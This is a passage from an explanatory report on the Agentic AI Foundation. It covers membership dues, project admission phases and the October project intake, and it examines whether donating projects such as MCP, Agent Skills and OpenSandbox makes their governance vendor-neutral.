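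Each project's maintainers decide what goes into the project. The Agent Skills maintainers, for example, decide whether to add a new field to SKILL.md. However, if someone offers the foundation a competing skill format, the Technical Committee and then the board decide whether to host it. The make-up of the maintainer group therefore matters a great deal to a project's users, and it varies by project. At Agent Router, nine maintainer seats are spread across Bloomberg, Nutanix, AMD, Tetrate and Netflix, and no company has a majority, according to the Agentic AI Foundation.

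Members at every level can also join working groups, which write proposals for the board and the committee but make no decisions. The board started seven groups, on subjects such as identity and trust, security and privacy, and payments by agents. Joining one is the easiest way for an organisation without a board seat to take part.

### What members pay and what they get

The Agentic AI Foundation publishes its dues. Every paying member must also belong to the Linux Foundation. Organisations that already belong pay a lower price, and others pay a higher price that includes Linux Foundation membership.

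| Level | Existing Linux Foundation members | Others | Part in decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum, at most eight | $350,000 | $370,000 | A board seat and a Technical Committee seat each |
| Gold | $200,000 | $220,000 | A vote for the shared board seat |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000 | $10,000 to $95,000 | Can nominate people for committees |
| Associate | Free | Free | No vote and no board seat |

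Silver dues depend on the number of employees across the whole corporate group. A start-up with 50 people pays $5,000 if it already belongs to the Linux Foundation, but a 50-person subsidiary of a company with 6,000 employees pays $75,000. Only approved nonprofits, universities and government bodies can be Associate members.

All eight Platinum places are taken, so another company can buy a Platinum board seat only if one of the eight gives up its place. At the lower price, Platinum members pay $2.8 million a year in total. Gold members probably pay more. The foundation's announcements of December, February, May and October name 47 of them, who at $200,000 each would pay $9.4 million for one board seat between them. Some may have left or negotiated a different price, but Platinum members still get much more influence for each dollar.

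Members at the lower levels pay largely for publicity and access. Gold members may submit up to four blog posts a year and Silver members two, and both get discounts on events and training. Gold members also meet the foundation's leaders once a year to comment on its direction.

### Why the foundation added a Sandbox phase

At first, projects could enter at one of two phases, Growth and Impact. Growth required a project to be "used successfully in production at a wide scale", and Impact required "wide-scale impact and substantial production deployments". In *Catch Them Early*, Surtani (2026) admitted that the two requirements were "nearly the same sentence". He thinks the foundation copied them from the CNCF without noticing how different its own situation was.

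The CNCF started in 2015 with Kubernetes, which drew on a decade of Google's experience. Cloud computing was nearly ten years old by then, and the CNCF had mature projects to choose from. Surtani says the field of AI agents is about two years old. He described the kinds of projects that kept applying and failing, such as a popular developer tool with a single maintainer or an agent framework whose founding company still wrote most of the code. The committee could reject such projects or stretch the meaning of Growth to admit them.

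The board and the committee instead approved a third phase below Growth and Impact, which Surtani announced on September 1, 2026. It is called Sandbox, the same name the CNCF uses for its entry stage. They also rewrote the test for Growth, so that only Impact now requires widespread use.

| Phase | What a project needs |
|---|---|
| Sandbox phase | A working implementation, a named and active maintainer, and either early outside interest or a credible case that the project should exist |
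| Growth | Production use by two unconnected organisations, code from at least two organisations over six months, and a growth plan that a sponsor on the Technical Committee accepts |
| Impact | Wide-scale use and substantial production deployments |

Suppose the pricing team published its repair environment as open-source software, with one programmer to maintain it and a few users. The old rules would have excluded the project, but it could now enter the Sandbox phase. There it would get standard infrastructure without funding, marketing or scanning. The committee would check on it after six months. Within twelve months, the programmer would have to find two unconnected organisations that use it in production and a second organisation to contribute code, then apply for Growth. If the programmer missed that deadline, the committee would discuss archiving the project.

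Surtani argues that projects should enter early because neutral rules are easier to set up in a young project than to impose on an established one. He cites the merger of OpenTracing and OpenCensus, two projects for monitoring software, and blames its difficulties on governance rather than code. One merger is weak evidence for a general rule, but the reasoning is plausible because a company has less to give up before its project becomes valuable.

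Surtani raises the worry that a foundation that admits projects easily will collect them to make itself look important, and he offers the twelve-month limit as the answer. The foundation has promised to publish how many projects it accepts, promotes and archives at each annual review, and he has asked readers to treat it as a sign of failure if no projects have been archived after two years. He also concedes that the twelve-month limit and the two-organisation test are judgement calls. The limit could be too short for a specification, which may need more than a year before two companies build products on it, and a committee that wants to avoid bad publicity could keep extending the discussion.

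### From a proposal to a hosted project

The foundation described how it admits projects on GitHub in June 2026, before it added the Sandbox phase. The pricing team would first fill in a public form there. The Agentic AI Foundation's *How to Submit your Project to the AAIF* lists what reviewers want to see, including good adoption, a healthy group of contributors and a realistic plan for the next six to twelve months. The proposal then appears on a public board where anyone can follow its progress. The team does not have to be a member of the foundation, and acceptance would not make it a member or give it a seat on the foundation's board.

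Next, the foundation's staff help the applicants prepare a presentation, and the Technical Committee reviews the project at one of its meetings. To pass, a project needs votes from more than half of all committee members, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. With eight members, that means five votes, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. The committee also chooses the project's phase. A project that passes goes to the Governing Board for final approval.

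The committee can ask for more information, tell applicants they are too early, or decline the project and give its reasons in public. Unsuccessful applicants can reapply after three months if they have made real progress. Other Linux Foundation bodies have stricter approval rules. *Project Proposals* from LF Edge, a sister organisation for computing outside central data centres, requires approval by two thirds of LF Edge's technical committee and by a majority of the board or of one of its committees.

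Once a project is accepted, the contributor transfers its assets. At LF Edge, the contributor signs an agreement that passes the project's name, whether or not it is a registered trademark, to LF Projects, LLC, which holds it for the community. The contributor also hands over the website address and the GitHub and social media accounts. Anthropic handed over much the same things with Agent Skills. The contributor can still use the code, as anyone can under an open licence, but needs the new owner's consent to publish a different version under the official name.

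These transfers do not always happen before the announcement. When Agent Router joined in September, its repository was still due to move to a new GitHub account, and the foundation promised that old links would redirect. Several OpenSandbox packages also kept Alibaba's name after the October announcement.

The last step is onboarding, in which the project adopts the Linux Foundation's standards for running open-source work, while its own people continue to write the software. In spring 2026, the foundation offered hosted projects access to paid GitHub features, including an AI coding assistant for maintainers, and to paid Cloudflare services.

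### How the four October projects came in

In its October 22 announcement, the Agentic AI Foundation did not give the phase of any of the four projects or the result of any vote, and its list of ten projects does not show phases either. The committee approved OpenEnv on October 6, and Open Responses adopted its technical charter on October 21. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a seat on the committee that reviewed their projects, while Hugging Face and Alibaba have none.

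Under the September criteria, Agent Skills should qualify for at least Growth, because dozens of products read the format and its maintainers come from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Open Responses would probably pass the test of production use, since Databricks and Vercel have working services, but it is unclear how much of the specification people outside OpenAI have written. OpenEnv's maintainers work at four companies, but they still describe the software as experimental, and the evidence of production use comes mostly from them. OpenSandbox has the fewest public signs of regular use, so it would best fit the Sandbox phase.

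However, projects in the Sandbox phase are supposed to get no marketing, and all four appeared in a press release at the foundation's main conference. Either the committee placed them all at Growth or above, or the foundation does not count a launch announcement as marketing. OpenSandbox's phase matters to anyone who plans to rely on it, because a project in the Sandbox phase would reach its twelve-month limit in October 2027.

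### What 305 members means

The founding announcement listed 49 members: eight Platinum, 18 Gold and 23 Silver. But Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) later cited a foundation figure of fewer than 40 members at launch.

| Date | New members announced | Total |
|---|---|---|
| December 9, 2025 | 49 | 49 |
| February 24, 2026 | 97 | 146 |
| May 18, 2026 | 43 | 190 |
| August 13, 2026 | – | 247 |
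| October 22, 2026 | 58 or 60 | 305 |

The largest jump came in February, which Nalley said was companies' first chance to join after the launch. He noted that the intake was more than double the number of companies that joined the CNCF in its first six months. Since May, the total has grown by just under 60 a quarter.

The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) reported 60 new members in the summary of its October release, but the text lists seven Gold, 33 Silver and 18 Associate members, which makes 58, and names 58 organisations. EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Reaches 305 Members as Quarterly Counts Diverge* (2026) pointed out that adding 58 to August's 247 gives 305. This makes 58 more likely to be correct, though 60 arrivals and two departures would produce the same total. The May figures are also off by one, since 146 and 43 make 189, not the 190 that the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced.

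These slips matter much less than what the total measures. It counts the organisations that have joined, most of which pay to do so. Huawei, with about 208,000 employees, counts the same as a start-up that pays $5,000. Nearly a third of October's newcomers are Associates, which pay nothing. One of them is NIST, which can now take part in the working groups but has no vote. An organisation can also join for publicity, or to watch its competitors, without ever using an MCP server or a skill.

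The membership total also doesn't show who does the work, since members don't have to contribute and non-members can. There are better figures for individual projects. Agentgateway had more than 300 active contributors from over 60 organisations in June, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *agentgateway Joins AAIF as an Open Gateway for Agentic AI Infrastructure* (2026). In September, Agent Router had 132 contributors from 21 organisations, and eleven organisations had publicly said they used it.

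## Whether moving a project to the foundation makes it neutral

The foundation says that all ten of its projects operate under "open, vendor-neutral governance". Manik Surtani said in the October keynote that when one company controls a project, "open is decided one release at a time", as Vaughan-Nichols reported.

1. A company that owns a standard can change it to its own advantage.
2. Handing over the name, the repository and the decision rules takes that power away.
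3. The people who decide afterwards represent those who depend on the standard.

If the first two are true, no company can decide a project's direction alone, which is how the foundation defines neutrality. The third supports the larger claim that the project will then serve everyone who uses it. Eight companies that sell AI models could share control of a format fairly and still neglect the businesses that write skills in it.

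### What an owner can do to an open project

The first premise can hold even though anyone can copy an open-source project. If Anthropic still owned Agent Skills, it could add a required field that only Claude Code could fill in. The pricing team could keep using the old version, but other people's new skills would use the official one, and developers of rival harnesses would have to add support for the field.

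The economists Daniel Yue and Frank Nagle distinguish access rights, which let a company use a technology, from control rights, which let it decide what happens to the technology later. An open licence gives everyone access rights but not control rights. If a company builds a product around someone else's technology, the owner can therefore wait until the company has spent its money and then change the technology to the company's disadvantage. Companies that fear such a "hold-up" invest less.

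*Igniting Innovation* (Yue and Nagle, 2025) tested this idea on PyTorch, software that many researchers use to build and train neural networks. Meta released PyTorch in 2017 and moved it to a new foundation within the Linux Foundation in September 2022. The software was open source before and after the move, so the move changed control of the project but not access to the code.

The researchers collected the code changes that 4,138 people made between April 2020 and September 2023, and worked out their employers from e-mail addresses and online profiles. They treated April to September 2022 as a transition, because some companies already knew of the plan. Their main measure was whether a contributor made at least one change in a given month. Their estimates imply these monthly rates:

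| Contributors | Before | Transition | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta employees | 12.1% | 15.8% | 12.4% |
| Employees of all other companies | 11.2% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| – of which chip makers | 9.9% | 18.0% | 20.2% |
| – of which cloud and application companies | 12.0% | 12.1% | 10.7% |
| People with no known company | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.4% |

In the paper's estimates, the rate for chip makers roughly doubled, and the rate for all outside companies rose by about 35%. The paper's text gives smaller increases, 47% and about 25%, because it divides by the later rate instead of the earlier one.

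The difference between chip makers and the rest fits the hold-up theory. Intel needs PyTorch to keep supporting its chips, and before 2022 Meta could have dropped that support on its own. An application developer needs only PyTorch's general functions, which Meta had little reason to break. Chip makers did not increase their work on TensorFlow, Google's rival software, relative to other companies. TensorFlow's ownership did not change, so the boom that followed ChatGPT's release probably doesn't explain chip makers' extra work on PyTorch.

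Total work on PyTorch hardly grew. Meta's employees had written more than 70% of all changes, and their activity fell after a burst during the transition. Yue and Nagle conclude that giving up control weakens the original owner's reason to invest, so shared governance is not always better for a project.

The study covers only PyTorch, and the change affected all of its contributors at once, so no comparison group was completely unaffected. After the transition, the increase for chip makers was statistically significant, but the increase for outside companies as a whole was not. Nagle's research group receives money from the Linux Foundation, which had no role in the analysis.

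The study measures who contributed, not who decided. As late as July 2024, nearly two years after the move, only Meta employees could merge changes into PyTorch, because Meta ran its own systems directly from the same code. Chip makers increased their work on PyTorch anyway. They may have relied on the new board, since the Linux Foundation told the researchers that support for different chips was the kind of issue brought to it. The results support the first premise well. On the second, they show that outside companies acted as if Meta had lost some of its power, though Meta still controlled which changes were merged.

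### Paid seats, employers and products

Melvin Carvalho questioned the foundation's neutrality within a day of its launch, writing on a W3C mailing list about web agents on December 10, 2025, that it "looks like a pay for access model". Carvalho cited the $350,000 Platinum membership, which includes a board seat and influence over new projects, and wondered whether there was room for a royalty-free effort alongside the foundation. Joshua Cornejo (2025) replied with links to the fees of the W3C and the Eclipse Foundation, another open-source body, and wrote that such fees mostly pay administrative staff.

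Cornejo is right that charging members is normal, but Carvalho objected to what the fees buy. The Agentic AI Foundation lists "direct input" on approving new projects among the benefits of Platinum membership. The request for royalty-free standards is easier to answer. MCP's specification, for example, is under the Apache 2.0 licence, so a company can build on it without paying or joining the foundation.

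The foundation's defenders reply that the board doesn't make technical decisions. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) announcement of December 2025 promised each project "full autonomy" over its technical direction. A Platinum member therefore can't buy a new feature in MCP, although the Platinum companies' seats on the Technical Committee give them a large say in which projects the foundation accepts.

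This reply strengthens a second objection, that a transfer does not by itself change who makes technical decisions if the foundation leaves them to the existing maintainers. The same announcement reassured developers that little would change and the same people would keep deciding. When those people work for the donor, the donor keeps most of its influence unless the project also changes its rules or adds maintainers from elsewhere.

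A third objection is that the donor's product can set the standard in practice. If most authors test their skills in Claude Code, they will write for how it behaves, even where the specification allows alternatives. Open Responses raises the same concern because it resembles OpenAI's API. *Why Companies “Democratise” Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study of open-source donations, warns that companies celebrate the public benefits in press releases, while their commercial incentives are often not visible.

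Defenders can point to the licences, which let anyone fork a project, meaning copy it and continue it under another name. The threat of a fork gives maintainers a reason to listen, but more for some projects than others. A company can run its own altered copy of OpenSandbox without asking anybody. A fork of MCP would have to use a different name, and it would be useful only if the makers of harnesses and tools moved to it together. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits, so such a move would be hard to coordinate.

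Defenders also point out that rivals take part. Nalley, who chairs the board, credited neutral governance with enabling OpenAI and Anthropic to collaborate on MCP Apps, which came out in January 2026 and lets a tool show forms and charts inside a conversation. But according to the Model Context Protocol blog, its developers had proposed MCP Apps in November 2025, before the donation, and ChatGPT already supported MCP when Anthropic gave it away. The donation may have made the partnership easier, but the two companies had reasons to cooperate while Anthropic still owned the protocol.

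### MCP since the donation

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has been at the foundation for a year, so it provides better evidence than the four new projects. Its current published rules give most of the power to two groups.

| Group | Members and employers | Powers |
|---|---|---|
| Lead maintainers | David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky (Anthropic) | Veto any decision; appoint and remove core maintainers; propose changes to the rules |
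| Other core maintainers | Peter Alexander and Paul Carleton (Anthropic), Caitie McCaffrey (Microsoft), Kurtis Van Gent (Google), Clare Liguori (AWS), Nick Cooper (OpenAI) | Vote on the specification; overrule the maintainers of individual parts |

The lead maintainers also belong to the core group, so Anthropic employs four of its eight members. The group has become more varied since the donation. Alexander, McCaffrey and Van Gent joined in January, according to Model Context Protocol's *January MCP Core Maintainer Update* (2026), and Liguori joined in April. Three of these four work outside Anthropic. The lead maintainers have not become more varied in the same way. The Model Context Protocol's April 2026 update announced that Delimarsky, who had moved from Microsoft to Anthropic, would join Soria Parra as a lead maintainer.

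Model Context Protocol documents from the time of the donation show that the leads' veto predates it. On December 5, 2025, four days before Anthropic announced the transfer, Soria Parra drafted the rules for replacing a lead (*Governance Succession and Amendment Procedures*, 2025). If one lead leaves, the other chooses the successor. The core maintainers choose only if no lead remains. Soria Parra considered an open election but rejected it as slow and potentially disruptive.

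Under the same document, changing the rules takes a vote of two thirds of the core maintainers, or six of the current eight, so Anthropic's four could not pass a change without help. But only a lead maintainer can propose a change. Even if all six other core maintainers wanted to abolish the veto, they couldn't vote on it unless Soria Parra or Delimarsky proposed it.

The donation did add an outside check. LF Projects, the Linux Foundation company that MCP now belongs to, must approve any change to the project's governance rules, so it can stop the leads from giving themselves more power. But the Linux Foundation has promised not to dictate MCP's technical direction.

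MCP's rules assign every role to a person rather than a company. If Soria Parra, one of its two leads, moved to Google, Anthropic could not name a replacement. This limits Anthropic's power, but while both leads work there, its employees can block any change and remove the people who vote on it. Judged by its written rules, MCP doesn't meet the foundation's own definition of neutrality.

In practice, the work has been shared more widely than the rules require. The July 2026 specification was the largest revision since MCP's launch. It removed the lasting session between a harness and an MCP server, so that any of a company's machines can answer any request. This mainly helps companies that run servers for many customers, such as Google, AWS and Cloudflare. Van Gent of Google led the proposal, and AWS contributed an extension for long-running tasks. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to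 Claude* (2026) announced support on the day of the release, but so did AWS and Cloudflare, so Anthropic had no obvious head start.

Newer rules also make sudden changes harder. *Specification Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy* (Delimarsky, 2026) requires that users get at least twelve months' notice before the project removes a feature. In November, the Model Context Protocol blog announced two releases a year, starting on March 30, 2027. A proposal that isn't ready will wait for the next release. In the final month before a release, only urgent fixes can be added, and each needs a vote of all the core maintainers. Van Gent wrote this plan, and Luca Chang, also from outside Anthropic, is one of three people managing the March release. The fixed calendar addresses part of Surtani's complaint, because a company can no longer easily time a new version to suit its own product.

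Outsiders can also advance within the Model Context Protocol project. Under its contributor rules, someone who has been active for two or three months can become a member with the support of two members from different organisations. A core or lead maintainer can also sponsor a newcomer alone. Members are still several steps below the roles that can vote on the specification.

It is hard to say how much of this is due to the donation. MCP introduced its layers of maintainers in July 2025, when Anthropic still owned it, and might have recruited people from Google and Microsoft anyway. The releases also can't show the full effect of the veto, because people may not write proposals that they expect the leads to reject. A better test of MCP's neutrality would be whether the leads accept a feature that Anthropic opposes and its competitors want, since Anthropic has agreed with the changes so far.

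### Who can change the four new projects

The settings in a project's GitHub account determine who can merge changes, and the October announcement did not list those people. The accounts and the named maintainers partly indicate who they are.

| Project | Before October 22 | After the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Skills | Anthropic held the account | Maintainers come from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and both leads work at Anthropic |
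| Open Responses | The specification's maintainers decided | The maintainers form the first steering committee |
| OpenEnv | A committee of several companies coordinated the work, with the code in Hugging Face's account | The project has its own account, and nine named maintainers work at four companies |
| OpenSandbox | Alibaba held the account | The project has its own account, and the announcement names no maintainer from another company |

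OpenEnv comes closest to meeting the foundation's definition, and it reached that point before the donation. When Hugging Face set up the committee in June, it wrote that the software would need to be "owned by all the major stakeholders". No company employs half of OpenEnv's maintainers. The project does less well on the third premise, because although the June announcement listed research groups at Berkeley and Stanford as supporters, everyone on the committee represented a company or a company's project. The companies' interests may differ from those of a university group that wants free tools.

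Agent Skills has changed more, at least formally, because engineers from two of Anthropic's main competitors now help maintain it. But Soria Parra leads both Agent Skills and MCP and chairs the Technical Committee. A company with a competing skill format would have to present it to a committee chaired by the lead maintainer of Agent Skills. The chair has only one of eight votes and can't reject a project alone, but this could still discourage applicants.

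The Agentic AI Foundation's website also makes it unclear who controls Agent Skills. Its *Projects* page links to `anthropics/skills`, the repository of examples that Anthropic kept, instead of the donated one. This is probably a mistake, but a developer who followed the link to propose a change would be sending the proposal to Anthropic.

The new charter for Open Responses gives outside companies a committee to join but changes little for now. OpenSandbox is at an even earlier stage, and other companies now have to supply people who can review and approve code.

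### Alibaba and the reach of governments

OpenSandbox is the hardest case because its donor, Alibaba, is at the centre of a dispute between the United States and China. In the Agentic AI Foundation's announcement, Alibaba's Xiaobin Xu said the company did not want the project's future "to be defined by a single company". Alibaba has little formal power at the foundation, which it joined in August as a Gold member without a board or committee seat of its own (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Its influence comes mostly from its engineers, who know the code best.

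In September 2026, three US security agencies accused Alibaba and five other Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one (*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, The Next Web, 2026). The accusation is about training models, and OpenSandbox doesn't contain one. But a company worried about Alibaba's conduct may reasonably ask who checks the code that isolates its agents.

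Shared governance can help with that worry. If Alibaba's engineers proposed a change that weakened the outbound filter, maintainers from other companies could read it and refuse to merge it. If it got through, users could go back to an earlier version. Both safeguards depend on people outside Alibaba who understand the code and have time to read it, and moving the project to a new account doesn't provide those people.

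A project's governance rules cannot override a law that forbids people to work together. The Linux Foundation is based in the United States and has to obey US sanctions. In October 2024, the developers of the Linux kernel removed about a dozen people with Russian links from its list of maintainers to comply with such sanctions. If the US government imposed similar sanctions on Alibaba, OpenSandbox might have to remove its most experienced maintainers even if every other contributor wanted them to stay.

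Lesser restrictions don't necessarily have that effect. The US government has limited exports to Huawei since 2019, yet Huawei is a Gold member of the Agentic AI Foundation and joined the PyTorch Foundation's board in 2023.

Chinese law could also affect OpenSandbox. In October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve agents. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases and would simplify licences for open-source exports. The OpenSandbox code already published therefore appears to be exempt. Alibaba might need approval before publishing an improvement that used one of the listed technologies, and the delay could matter if the improvement fixed a security flaw.

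If either government cut Alibaba off, the other contributors would still have the code, the name and the right to continue, but they might not have enough people. Meta's engineers did most of the work on PyTorch even after the transfer, and a young project that suddenly lost its donor would have a much harder time.

Governments have more power over hosted services than over code that people have already copied. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an export-control order against two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Both went offline worldwide for 18 days, according to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, which argues against such restrictions. Open formats could have reduced the disruption, though they could not have kept the models running. The pricing team could have moved its skill folder to another company's agent, or used Open Responses to send requests to another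 provider. A copy of OpenSandbox on the team's own machines would have kept working throughout.
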